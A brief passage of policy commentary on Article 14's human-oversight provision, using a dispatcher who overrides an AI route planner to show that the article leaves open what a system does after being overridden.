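Article 14 also doesn't specify what a system should do after an override. A dispatcher who sends the van to B has overridden the planner's output, even if the planner's next route leads back to the flooded road. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the article doesn't explicitly prohibit it.
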